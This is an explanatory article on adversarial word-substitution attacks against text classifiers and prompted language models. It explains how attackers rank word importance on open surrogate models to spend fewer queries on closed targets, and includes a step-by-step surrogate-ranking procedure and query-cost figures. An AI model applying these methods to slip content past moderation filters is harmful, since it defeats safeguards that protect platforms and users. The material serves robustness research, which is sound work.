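# Word-importance rankings from open models in attacks on closed language models

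## What is a word-importance ranking, and why take one from another model?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misjudges it, although a person would judge it as before. The idea comes from image recognition, where the alteration is a faint change in pixel values. In text, it is usually a few swapped words. Researchers build such texts to test how fragile a model is, but people can also use them to get messages past automated moderators.

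A word-importance ranking lists the words of an input in order of how much each affects a model's output. Attackers use it to decide which words to change first. They can compute the ranking by querying the model under attack, called the target model, or by using a surrogate model, an open model that they run offline in the target's place.

*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an attack on a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The reviewer complains that "the film lapses too often into sugary sentiment" and never delivers the fireworks that its style promises. The classifier rated the review negative. It rated the review positive after the attack changed "sentiment" to "emotions" and left the other 19 words alone.

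Besides changing the label, such an attack must preserve the text's meaning and change few of its words. Attackers usually enforce the first constraint with a separate language model that scores the similarity between the old and new sentences, and the second with a cap on the share of words replaced. Both checks are rough proxies. In another of the printed examples, "movie thinks" became "cinematography concepts", and in a third, the film title *High Fidelity* became "high faithful". Both counted as successes, although no careful reader would accept either replacement as a synonym.

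### The two stages of a word-substitution attack

Methods for attacking image models do not carry over directly to text. An attacker can change a pixel by an amount too small to see, using the model's derivatives to find the most damaging change. Words have no in-between values. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that applying the same derivatives to text produces invalid characters or word sequences, and that readers easily notice even small edits.

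So attackers choose among real words. If each of the W words in an input has T possible substitutes, the input has (T + 1)^W possible versions (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021, *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*). A 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word has about 10^34.

Nobody can search that space exhaustively, so attackers commonly rank the words by importance, then go down the list trying replacements until the label changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the classic example, TextFooler, to attack several classifiers, including BERT, then a leading language model.

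In the first stage TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the target's confidence in the correct label falls. Write p(Y | X) for the probability that the target gives to label Y on input X, and X∖w for the input without the word w. The deletion score of w is then

I(w) = p(Y | X) − p(Y | X∖w)

Suppose (the figures are invented) that the classifier is 80% confident that the review above is negative, and 55% confident once "sugary" is gone. The word scores 0.25. If a deletion tips the label over to some other label Z, TextFooler adds a second term, the rise in confidence in Z:

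I(w) = [p(Y | X) − p(Y | X∖w)] + [p(Z | X∖w) − p(Z | X)]

A word whose removal takes the review from 80% negative to 40% negative therefore scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, while one whose removal takes it to 51% scores 0.29. The extra term raises the rank of any word whose removal alone flips the label. TextFooler then sorts the words by score and drops stop words such as "the" and "when".

In the second stage, TextFooler takes the top-ranked word and collects up to 50 near-synonyms from word vectors designed for that purpose. It keeps those with the same part of speech, discards any that lower the sentence's similarity score below a threshold, and sends the target one version of the text for each remaining candidate. If any versions change the label, TextFooler returns the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the target's confidence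 most and moves to the next word.

The order in which words are attacked matters a great deal. On MR, a dataset of film-review sentences about 20 words long, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues instead picked the words at random, keeping the share of changed words and the replacement stage the same, accuracy was 68.3%. On news-topic classification, accuracy after the attack was 12.5% with the ranking and 80.8% with random selection. In a sample of 100 reviews altered to fool a different classifier, the labels human judges gave to the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time.

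The deletion score has a weakness that more queries can't fix. Removing a word may leave a sentence that is ungrammatical or means something else. Maheshwary and colleagues argue that a drop in confidence may therefore come from the damaged sentence as much as from the missing word.

### Counting successes and queries

Attacks are usually measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes an error. Normally, only inputs the model first answered correctly are counted. TextFooler lowers BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%, so its ASR is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or about 87%. Hossam and colleagues instead use the difference between the two accuracies, which they call the attack rate and which would be 74.5 points here. Figures from different papers therefore often need converting before they can be compared.

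The constraints can change the ASR even more than the arithmetic does. In *LimeAttack*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also ran TextFooler against BERT on MR, but counted an attack as a success only if it changed fewer than 10% of the words. The ASR was 46.5%. The cap probably explains most of the difference, since TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words on average in the original experiment, though other details of the two set-ups may also differ.

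Ranking also requires queries to the target model. Ranking n words by deletion takes n + 1 queries, one for the original text and one for each shortened version. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) singles out this step because it takes so many queries. The replacement stage then adds more. The table compares the number of ranking queries with the average total queries that Jin and colleagues report. The last two columns come from simple arithmetic on average text lengths.

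| Target and dataset | Average length in words | Queries in total | Queries for ranking | Ranking's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR film reviews | 20 | 166 | about 21 | 13% |
| BERT, IMDB film reviews | 215 | 1,134 | about 216 | 19% |
| Convolutional network, IMDB film reviews | 215 | 524 | about 216 | 41% |

Ranking therefore uses a larger share of the queries when texts are long and the target is easy to fool. In all three cases, an attacker who got the ranking without querying the target would still have to make most of the queries.

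Whether that matters depends on the query budget, the number of calls to the target that the attacker allows per input. Attackers of real services face quotas, fees and the risk that a defender notices the traffic, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) note in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Zhu and colleagues chose a budget of 100 queries per text because a free Hugging Face service typically allowed 200 calls a minute. After 100 queries, an attacker ranking the words of an average IMDB review by deletion is less than half finished and has not yet tried any replacements on the target.

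### What the attacker can see

Everything so far assumes that the target reports its confidence, but many targets do not. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, gradients and scores, and does not need to delete words to rank them. Gradient saliency ranks all the words at once, measuring each word's importance by the derivative of the output with respect to the word's embedding (its numerical representation). With score access, the model is a black box that returns a probability or confidence with each answer, as in TextFooler. An attacker with label-only access sees only the answer or class.

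One provider's technology can appear in both black-box forms, returning confidence scores in one setting and only a label in another. According to *TextDecepter* (2020), the language services of Google, AWS and Azure then returned confidence scores, while an application such as a social network's toxic-content filter would show its users only a decision. A language model prompted to classify can also be a label-only target. Zhu and colleagues tested ChatGPT this way, telling it to answer with one word, "positive" or "negative".

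The deletion score doesn't work well when the target returns only a label, because the attacker has to set p(Y | X) to 1 if the target returns Y and 0 otherwise. In the invented example above, deleting "sugary" lowered the confidence in "negative" from 80% to 55%, but the label stayed "negative", so the word now scores 0, as does every other word whose removal doesn't change the label.

Zhu and colleagues assume that deleting one word hardly ever changes the label. TextFooler's results support this indirectly. To flip BERT's label on a 20-word review, it had to replace about three words, even though it started with those it ranked highest. The evidence is indirect because deleting a word is a cruder change than swapping in a synonym, and a review close to the boundary between the two labels may well flip on a single deletion. But for a typical review, nearly all the words tie at zero, and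 the attacker has used n queries without learning which word to try first.

An attacker can rank words even when the target returns only labels. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) first replaces many words at random to get a text that the target misclassifies. It then learns which words matter from the label changes that further substitutions cause. Because such a text can lie close to the decision boundary, replacing a single word is more likely to change the label.

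For a text of n words, LimeAttack makes n copies of the original text, each with a random set of words masked, and collects the target model's label for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the label from which words were present, and uses each word's coefficient as its importance score. This technique is based on LIME, a standard tool for explaining individual predictions.

The resulting order helps. With a budget of 1,000 queries against BERT on MR, the LIME ranking gave an ASR of 39.3%, compared with 30.1% for random order. On SST-2, a second sentiment dataset, the figures were 36.5% and 32.1%. These margins are far smaller than the one Jin and colleagues measured with full scores. Yes-or-no answers carry less information than the same number of probabilities, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to this. LimeAttack also still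 uses about one query per word before it tries any replacement.

### Taking the order, or taking the whole text

A surrogate model avoids both problems. The attacker has its weights, so they can compute scores and gradients and rank the words without querying the target. A ranking computed this way and used against the target is called a surrogate ranking, while one computed by querying the target is called a target ranking. An attack with a surrogate ranking works as follows.

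1. Pick an open model that does the target's task, or train one on similar public data. To attack a BERT classifier of IMDB film reviews, Hossam and colleagues trained their surrogate on Yelp's reviews of businesses.
2. Run the input through the surrogate, score every word and sort the words by score.
3. Take the highest word on the list that is still unchanged, collect synonyms for it and discard those that break the constraints.
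4. Send the target one version of the text for each remaining synonym. If the label changes, keep the version closest in meaning to the original and stop.
5. If the label holds, keep the most promising version and return to step 3, until the words or the query budget run out.

The attacker queries the target only in step 4. In step 5, "most promising" has a clear meaning only if the attacker can see the target's scores. Explain2Attack, like TextFooler, keeps the version on which the target's confidence is lowest. An attacker who sees only labels needs another rule. LimeAttack keeps a mix of the versions most similar to the original, the least similar ones and a few random ones. A surrogate ranking therefore solves the tie problem in the first stage of the attack, but a version of the problem remains in the second.

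The other option is to run both stages on the surrogate and send the target only the finished adversarial text. This is text transfer, and it can take as few as one query. It relies on transferability, which means that an example that fools a surrogate also fools a different model. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the term this way for images.

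Their usual measure, the fooling rate, is the share of examples that fooled the surrogate that also fool the target. It can make an attack look more effective than it is. If an attacker fools the surrogate on 60 texts out of 100, and 30 of those fool the target, the fooling rate is 50%, but the ASR over all 100 texts is 30%.

Surrogate rankings and text transfer require different kinds of agreement between the models. A surrogate ranking works only if both models' predictions depend on roughly the same words. If the surrogate ranks a useless word first, the attacker wastes some queries on it, sees from the target's answers that changing it has no effect, and moves down the list. Text transfer requires closer agreement, because the particular replacements that changed the surrogate's prediction must also change the target's, and the target's answer comes too late to correct anything. Jin and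 colleagues found that TextFooler's texts transferred only moderately. A failed transfer is weak evidence about whether the two models agree on which words matter, so evidence against text transfer does not automatically count against surrogate rankings.

### Where the idea came from

Attacks through a stand-in model began with images. Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned only labels. They had the service label 150 digits and trained a stand-in on the results. They then used the stand-in's derivatives to generate new images where its output was changing fastest, and sent those to MetaMind for labels. After six rounds, they altered test images to fool the stand-in, and MetaMind's model misclassified up to 84.24% of them. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes the same kind of attack on classifiers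 hosted by Amazon and Google.

One of the two methods that Papernot and colleagues used to alter images already relied on a ranking. It sorted the pixels by a saliency value computed on the substitute and changed them in that order until the substitute misclassified the image. The target received only the finished image. Training the substitute also required querying the target. One variant began with 100 hand-drawn digits and built up a training set of 6,400 images, all labelled by the target. A surrogate trained on public data does not need these queries.

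Text attacks first used gradients. According to Maheshwary and colleagues, HotFlip (2017) used them to decide which characters to flip, and other white-box attacks soon used them to find important words. Attacks without access to gradients queried the target model instead. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), a survey, describes DeepWordBug, which scored the importance of each word in a black-box setting, and TextBugger, which had a white-box version that ranked words by gradients and a black-box version that queried the target piece by piece. TextFooler followed in 2019. Several attacks from 2020 used a language model to propose replacement words and, as Maheshwary and colleagues observe, ranked words much as TextFooler did.

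Explain2Attack combined the two lines of work in 2020. Hossam and colleagues kept TextFooler's replacement stage and its queries to the target, and took only the word ranking from a substitute model. In a follow-up, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that a ranking learned from another model misses useful information from the target. They report that adding some of the target's outputs and data to the method improved both the attack rate and the average number of queries, with limited overhead.

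## How is word importance computed on an open model?

An attacker who runs a surrogate model can inspect everything inside it, and so can choose among several ways of scoring words. These methods take anywhere from one run of the model to about a thousand for a short review, and they tend to rank the same words differently. Most of them measure how a change to the text affects one number, which represents how strongly the model favors its predicted label, so the attacker must first get that number from the model.

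### Reading a language model as a classifier

A classifier such as BERT returns a probability for each label. A generative language model instead returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To use it as a sentiment classifier, an attacker puts the review into a prompt that asks for a one-word answer and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, make this comparison with log-odds. For a review X that the model considers negative,

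ℓ(X) = log P("negative" | X) − log P("positive" | X)

Log-odds of 0 mean that the model gives both answers the same probability. Log-odds of 4 mean that it gives "negative" about 55 times the probability of the other answer, which is a probability of 0.982 if there are only two possible answers.

The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and scales the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The scaling factor is the same for both answers and cancels out in the subtraction, so ℓ is the difference between their logits. The attacker gets ℓ from one forward pass, meaning one run of the model from input to output, without generating any text.

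"negative", "Negative" and "negative" with a space in front are different tokens, so Chlenski and colleagues add up the probabilities of nine such variants for each answer before taking logarithms. Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.60, "Negative" 0.12, "positive" 0.010 and "Positive" 0.005, and spreads the rest over irrelevant tokens. The log-odds are then log(0.72 / 0.015), or about 3.9. With more than two labels, each pair of labels has its own log-odds, so a classifier with four topics has six. An attacker who wants a single number can compare the current label with the most probable other label.

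This readout works better on some open models than on others. Chlenski and colleagues gave true-or-false questions to Qwen 2.5 models with and without instruction training. In the instruction-trained models, the log-odds separated true from false more clearly as model size increased. Without that training, the log-odds stayed near zero at every size, so those models would make poor surrogates for a prompted classifier.

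### Deleting and masking words

The deletion score that TextFooler computes from the target's probabilities works just as well with a surrogate's log-odds:

I_del(w) = ℓ(X) − ℓ(X∖w)

For a text of n words it takes n + 1 forward passes. A close relative, masking, leaves the gap in place. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, replace the word with a placeholder for an unknown word, written □ here, and record the fall in the probability of the correct label Y:

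I_mask(w) = p(Y | X) − p(Y | X with □ in place of w)

Replacing a word with a placeholder, instead of deleting it, keeps the sentence's length and word order, although a placeholder may be as unusual an input for the model as a gap. The choice hardly seems to matter. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) tried both methods in attacks on BERT using the MR film reviews, with replacement words from HowNet, a database of word meanings. The attack success rate was 53.6% with either method.

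A linear model is a simple surrogate that shows what these scores measure. It adds up a fixed weight for each word to get the log-odds that a review is negative. In the review "A dreadful film with dull music", "dreadful" adds 3, "dull" adds 1.5, "music" subtracts 0.5 and the other words add nothing, so the log-odds are 4.

| Word deleted | Log-odds | Probability of "negative" | Score in log-odds | Score in probability |
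|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 | 0.982 | – | – |
| "dreadful" | 1.0 | 0.731 | 3.0 | 0.251 |
| "dull" | 2.5 | 0.924 | 1.5 | 0.058 |
| "music" | 4.5 | 0.989 | −0.5 | −0.007 |

With two labels, both scales always rank the words in the same order, because the probability rises whenever the log-odds rise. But the relative sizes of the scores differ. "Dreadful" scores twice as high as "dull" in log-odds and more than four times as high in probability, because the probability curve flattens as it approaches 1.

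An attacker who only ranks the words can ignore the size of the gaps between their scores, unless the model is so confident that rounding removes the gaps. Chlenski and colleagues found log-odds beyond 30 in GPT-4.1. If deleting a word lowered the log-odds from 30 to 25, the probability would still round to 1 at ten decimal places. Log-odds avoid this problem, and an attacker can always compute them on an open model.

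Changing the scale doesn't help when any one of several words is enough to decide the label. Suppose the review is "A dreadful, awful film", and the surrogate gives log-odds of 4 if the text contains "dreadful", "awful" or both, and −4 if it contains neither. Deleting either word leaves the other, so the log-odds stay at 4. Both words therefore score zero, the same as "film", even though they alone decide the label. Deleting words in pairs would reveal this, but it takes another 190 passes for a 20-word review and 23,005 for a 215-word one.

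### Using gradients

An attacker can use gradients to score every word at once. A backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the log-odds with respect to each number in each word's embedding. For a word w with embedding e_w, these derivatives form a list g_w. Both e_w and g_w usually contain hundreds of numbers, so the attacker has to reduce g_w to a single score.

One way is to take its length, the gradient norm:

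I_norm(w) = ‖g_w‖

Computing the gradient norm for every word takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. A word's gradient norm is the fastest rate at which the log-odds can change when its embedding moves slightly in any direction. The norm has no sign, so a word that pulls towards "positive" can rank as high as one that pulls towards "negative". An attacker can only swap the word for permitted synonyms, whose embeddings may be far away and in directions in which the log-odds change little.

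These weaknesses may explain why the gradient norm gives uneven results. Yoo and colleagues tested it with the derivative of the model's training loss. They computed all their rankings on the target, so the differences between methods can't come from a second model. Against BERT on MR, with replacements from HowNet, the gradient norm gave an ASR of 56.6%, compared with 48.8% when the attack took the words in random order. On SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the gradient norm gave 68.4%, while random order gave 82.6% and deletion gave 84.8%. Deletion and masking did at least as well as the gradient norm in 12 of 15 comparisons, so white-box access does not guarantee a better ranking.

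Gradient times input keeps the sign, at the same cost. It multiplies each number in the embedding by its derivative and adds up the results:

I_g×i(w) = e_w · g_w

This estimates how far the log-odds would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. It assumes a constant derivative, but in a real network the derivative changes as the embedding shrinks.

Ding and Koehn (2021) tested methods of scoring word importance in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*. They had language models predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, then checked whether the highest-scoring noun before the verb matched that prediction. On news text, gradient times input passed 55.1% of the time on a Transformer, the type of network behind BERT and current language models. Choosing nouns at random would pass about half the time. In a preliminary study, the gradient norm did much worse than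 gradient times input.

Integrated gradients address the problem by taking the derivative at many points instead of one. The attacker chooses a neutral baseline text with embeddings b, often made up of padding tokens, and moves all the embeddings from b to their actual values e in small steps:

I_IG(w) = Σ_d (e_w,d − b_w,d) × ∫₀¹ ∂ℓ(b + α(e − b)) / ∂e_w,d dα

Here d runs over the numbers in the embedding, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. In practice, an average over a fixed number of steps replaces the integral. Ding and Koehn used 100 steps, which takes about 100 forward and 100 backward passes. Integrated gradients passed their test 73.4% of the time, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added, passed 84.2% with 30 copies. Those tests concern grammar, so they are only indirect evidence about which words an attacker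 of a sentiment classifier should change.

The review with two sufficient words shows what the extra passes can achieve. Let x and y be 1 if "dreadful" and "awful" are present and 0 if they are absent. One formula that behaves as described is

ℓ = 8 × min(1, x + y) − 4

With both words present, x + y is 2 and the minimum stays at 1 after a small change in either word, so both derivatives are 0. The gradient norm and gradient times input therefore wrongly give each word a score of 0, as deletion does. Integrated gradients start with x and y at 0 and raise them together. Each derivative is 8 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so each word scores 4. The two scores add up to the full difference of 8 between the baseline and the review.

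A weakness of integrated gradients is that the scores depend on the choice of baseline, and no baseline is obviously correct. The points between the baseline and the input also don't correspond to real text, so the model's behaviour there may reveal little about how it responds to actual words.

In the linear example, deletion, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give 3, 1.5 and −0.5 in log-odds. The signed methods give different scores only when the effect of one word depends on the others, as it does in any modern language model.

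### Attention weights

Transformers build up the representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens, and attention weights set the proportions of the mixture. Each layer contains several sets of these weights, called heads. In a generative model, the attacker can look at the last position in the prompt, where the answer is about to appear, and average the weight that it gives to each earlier token over all L layers and H heads:

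I_att(w) = (1 / LH) × Σ_l Σ_h A_l,h(last position, w)

Averaging attention weights takes one forward pass and no backward pass. Other versions use the largest weight instead of the average, or combine the layers through attention rollout. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers to trace information back to the input words. Chlenski and colleagues found that the choice of method matters a lot. Average and maximum attention had a squared correlation between about 0.67 and 0.96, but rollout's squared correlation with either was at most 0.054.

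Attention weights measure how much information the model takes from a word, but not whether that information favours "negative" or "positive". The weights are never below zero, so "dreadful" and "delightful" could score the same in a mixed review.

These rankings can also be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes an experiment that created ten variants of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, by making small random changes to its attention weights. The average rank correlation between the variants' word rankings was 0.637. The experiment covered only ten sentences, but the changes were meant to be no larger than the differences between training runs.

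### From tokens to words

Gradient and attention methods score each token, so an attacker who wants to replace a whole word has to combine the scores of its tokens. For example, a tokenizer may split "dreadful" into "dread" and "ful". Yoo and colleagues average over the pieces of a word in their gradient method, and Chlenski and colleagues add up the attention weights. Deletion and masking don't require this step if the attacker removes whole words.

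The rule for combining token scores into word scores can change the ranking. Suppose "dread" scores 0.4, "ful" scores 0 and "dull", a single token, scores 0.3. Adding ranks "dreadful" first with 0.4, while averaging ranks it second with 0.2. Adding suits methods whose scores divide up a total, such as integrated gradients. When every token has a positive score, as with attention, adding favours long and rare words because they tend to split into more tokens. Averaging corrects for this but gives too low a score to words whose meaning is mostly in one token. Both rules produce a ranking of whole words, so the attacker can use it on a target model that splits text differently.

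### Words that matter and words that can be replaced

The scores so far measure whether a word matters to the surrogate's prediction. The attacker can't send the target a review with a word missing, so they need to know whether a permitted replacement would change the prediction. Even an important word may have no replacement that does.

In the linear example, suppose the best permitted replacement for "dreadful" is "awful", with a weight of 2.8, and the best for "dull" is "subdued", with a weight of 0.1. Replacing "dreadful" lowers the log-odds by 0.2, while replacing "dull" lowers them by 1.4. The deletion score ranks "dreadful" first, but the attacker should start with "dull".

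Constraints on replacements widen the gap. When Wang and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on MR, its ASR was 89.8%. The ASR fell to 31.4% after they barred TextFooler from changing names and pronouns, capped the share of words it could change at 40%, and tightened the similarity checks. On the longer IMDB reviews it fell only from 98.7% to 76.0%, perhaps because a long review offers more words to choose from. TextFooler ranked words by deletion throughout, so the drop came from the added constraints.

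Looser rules even admit replacements that reverse the meaning. One attack in the same paper turned "this silly film" into "this wonderful film".

Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) builds replacements into the ranking. As Yoo and colleagues implement it, it multiplies the masking score by the largest fall in confidence that any permitted replacement achieves:

I_PWWS(w) = I_mask(w) × max over w′ of [p(Y | X) − p(Y | X with w′ in place of w)]

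If we use log-odds for simplicity, "dreadful" scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and "dull" scores 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1, so "dull" comes first. The next table gives the attack success rate (ASR) that Yoo and colleagues measured against BERT on the MR movie-review dataset with three sources of replacement words. Greedy search, in the last column, tries every replacement for every word, keeps the best one and starts again, so it doesn't use a fixed ranking.

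| Source of replacements | Random order | Gradient norm | Deletion | PWWS | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 48.8% | 56.6% | 53.6% | 73.6% | 78.6% |
| WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms | 53.4% | 53.4% | 54.0% | 58.2% | 59.4% |
| Nearest word vectors | 17.6% | 19.8% | 17.0% | 21.0% | 20.6% |

PWWS beat deletion with all three sources, by 20 points with HowNet and about 4 with the others. Deletion barely beat random order. Jin and colleagues found a large effect, but they let the random-order attack change only as many words as the ranked attack, while Yoo and colleagues let it continue through the whole text. Without that limit, a good order lets the attack succeed with fewer changes. On Yelp reviews with HowNet, successful attacks changed 7.5% of the words with random order, 5.1% with deletion and 3.1% with PWWS.

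Yoo and colleagues doubt that PWWS is worth using, because it needs so many queries. On MR with HowNet, it took 205 queries per successful attack, compared with 59 for deletion and 214 for greedy search. An attacker with a surrogate can test replacements offline, which removes most of that objection. But the ranking then depends on how the surrogate reacts to particular replacements. If the surrogate ranks "dull" high because it treats "subdued" as less negative, but the target treats the two words as equally negative, the high rank is a mistake. For a PWWS ranking to work on the target, the two models therefore need some of the closer agreement that text transfer requires.

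Estimating importance from gradients takes less computation. Replacing w with w′ lowers the log-odds by roughly (e_w − e_w′) · g_w, where e is a word's embedding and g_w is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to e_w. One backward pass therefore covers every synonym of every word. The estimate is least reliable when the two embeddings are far apart. An attacker can also simply remove from the list any word that has no permitted replacement, which doesn't require a model.

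Ranking one text on a surrogate takes the following numbers of passes, assuming 100 steps for integrated gradients and 50 possible replacements per word for PWWS.

| Method | 20-word review | 215-word review |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 forward | 1 forward |
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | 100 forward, 100 backward | 100 forward, 100 backward |
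| Deletion or masking | 21 forward | 216 forward |
| PWWS | 1,021 forward | 10,966 forward |

Even the largest of these figures is manageable for a single text on a small open model, but it becomes a burden for large models or thousands of texts. The true-or-false benchmark that Chlenski and colleagues used contains 3,270 prompts with 476,154 words to delete, and they tested a random sample of 10,000 of those words.

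### How much the methods disagree on one model

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared integrated gradients, LIME (the local linear method that LimeAttack adapts), attention and several related methods. The researchers applied each method to the same trained models on five tasks, with 500 inputs per task, and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the methods' rankings agreed. Kendall's τ is the number of word pairs that two methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

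On DistilBERT, the average τ between methods other than attention was 0.11, which means two methods ordered a pair of words the same way about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On an older, simpler recurrent network, the average was 0.43, or about 71% of pairs. Attention agreed poorly with the other methods on both models, with an average τ of 0.17.

How closely two methods agree can depend heavily on the type of model. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which both compare the input with a baseline, had a τ of 0.87 on the recurrent network for SST-2 sentiment classification but 0.05 on DistilBERT. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) also suggests, based on experiments with tables of personal data, that disagreement may increase with the complexity of the model.

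Researchers draw different conclusions from such figures. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, hold that a trained model has one correct ranking for each prediction, so if methods disagree, at least one must be wrong. Neely and colleagues reply, in effect, that a ranking reflects only a small part of what a model does, and that many rankings may be equally faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the stricter point that disagreement is informative only if the methods measure the same output with the same baseline and the same kind of change to the text.

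The example with two sufficient words supports Neely and colleagues. Deletion gives each word 0 and integrated gradients give each word 4. Both are right, because deletion measures the effect of losing a single word and integrated gradients divide up the effect of losing both. An attacker choosing between the methods needs to know which order leads to a successful replacement soonest, since asking which method is true to the model doesn't settle the choice.

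Rank correlation may also make the disagreement look worse than it is. Jukić and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores for the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06. A second method gives "great" 0.80 and the other words the same small scores in reverse order. Both methods score "great" far above the other words. But of the 21 pairs of words, only the 6 that include "great" are in the same order, so τ is (6 − 15) / 21, or −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.99.

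On real data the effect is smaller. Across four datasets, Jukić and colleagues report average agreement on DistilBERT of 0.15 to 0.18 by Kendall's τ and 0.28 to 0.36 by Pearson's correlation. They take the higher figures as the better estimate, but the two statistics have different scales. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.30 corresponds to a τ of about 0.19, so much of the gap would appear even if small scores caused no problems. This is only a rough guide, because importance scores aren't normally distributed. Even the highest Pearson average, 0.36, is low.

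Chlenski and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that the bottom of a ranking is mostly noise. They repeatedly ran GPT-4o on the same prompts with sentences deleted. The sentence scores from two runs had a Pearson correlation of 0.953 but a Spearman rank correlation of 0.869. The two measures have similar scales. They attribute the difference to the many sentences with scores near zero, whose order changed from run to run.

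For judging an attack, the share of the top three words that two methods have in common would be more useful than Kendall's τ or Pearson's correlation, because TextFooler had to change about three words in a typical MR review. Kendall's τ counts the order of words the attacker will never reach as much as the order of the top words, and a single dominant word can push Pearson's correlation close to 1.

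The methods also agree least on inputs that are easy for the model. Jukić and colleagues sorted inputs by how often the model classified them correctly over five rounds of training. The average Pearson correlation between methods was 0.24 to 0.34 for inputs it got right every time, and 0.36 to 0.50 for those it got right two or three times. They suggest that easy inputs contain so much evidence for the label that small changes hardly affect the prediction. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when either of two words is sufficient for the label. Attackers normally start from inputs that the target classifies correctly. If those inputs are also easy for the surrogate, its word ranking will depend heavily on the choice of method.

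Training can reduce the disagreement between methods. Jukić and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the model's internal representation of each word close to its embedding. With this penalty, the average Pearson correlation between methods for DistilBERT on SST rose from 0.28 to 0.60, and the model classified reviews almost as well as before. An attacker who trains their own surrogate could do the same, but a ranking that all methods agree on may still be wrong for the target.

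## Do different models agree on which words matter?

A surrogate model's word ranking helps an attacker only if the target model depends on the same words. Rankings from different language models agree moderately on which sentences of a prompt matter, but much less on which single words do. They agree most when one sentence clearly decides the answer, and an attacker can often identify such prompts without querying the target.

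### Eleven models, the same deletions

Chlenski and colleagues, a team at Meta, ran the most direct test. They gave eleven models the 3,270 prompts of BoolQ, a benchmark of true-or-false questions that each come with a passage. They deleted the sentences of every prompt one at a time, 27,516 deletions in all, and recorded how much each deletion changed the log-odds of "true" against "false".

Five of the models were open and ran on the team's own hardware: Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other six ran behind an API: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. The team counted all six as closed, but anyone can download the Llama weights, so half of the 30 open-closed pairs have a target that is open in practice. The team left out Claude and GPT-5 because those models return no probabilities, so the study provides no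 direct evidence on targets that return only labels, where a surrogate ranking would help most.

To compare a surrogate S with a target T, the team used the squared correlation of their deletion scores:

F_attr = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

Here Δℓ lists the scores of every deleted sentence in every prompt, and r² is the share of the variation in the target's scores that a linear function of the surrogate's scores explains. The same calculation on the two models' log-odds for the unaltered prompts measures how well their predictions agree.

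| Quantity compared | Pairs of models | Lowest r² | Median r² | Highest r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Open with closed | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Sentence deletions | Open with closed | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Predictions | All 55 pairs | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Sentence deletions | All 55 pairs | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

An r² of 0.40 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. The team's repeated runs of GPT-4o imply that a perfect open surrogate could reach an r² of 0.95, so random variation in the closed models' answers explains almost none of the disagreement.

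Some of the agreement comes from the layout of the prompts. Deleting the question pushes every model away from the answer it gave, whatever the passage contains. To measure this effect, the team shuffled one model's scores among segments with the same role, position and answers. The median r² over all pairs was still 0.175. On passage sentences alone, the shuffled scores gave 0.017, while the real scores gave 0.40 over all pairs and 0.37 for open-closed pairs. The 0.37 is the fairest figure for an attacker who edits the passage but not the instructions.

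The models agree less on the order of the sentences' scores than on their size. Within a single prompt, the Spearman rank correlation between two models' sentence scores averaged 0.41 for the median pair. It is probably this low because it also counts the many sentences with scores near zero.

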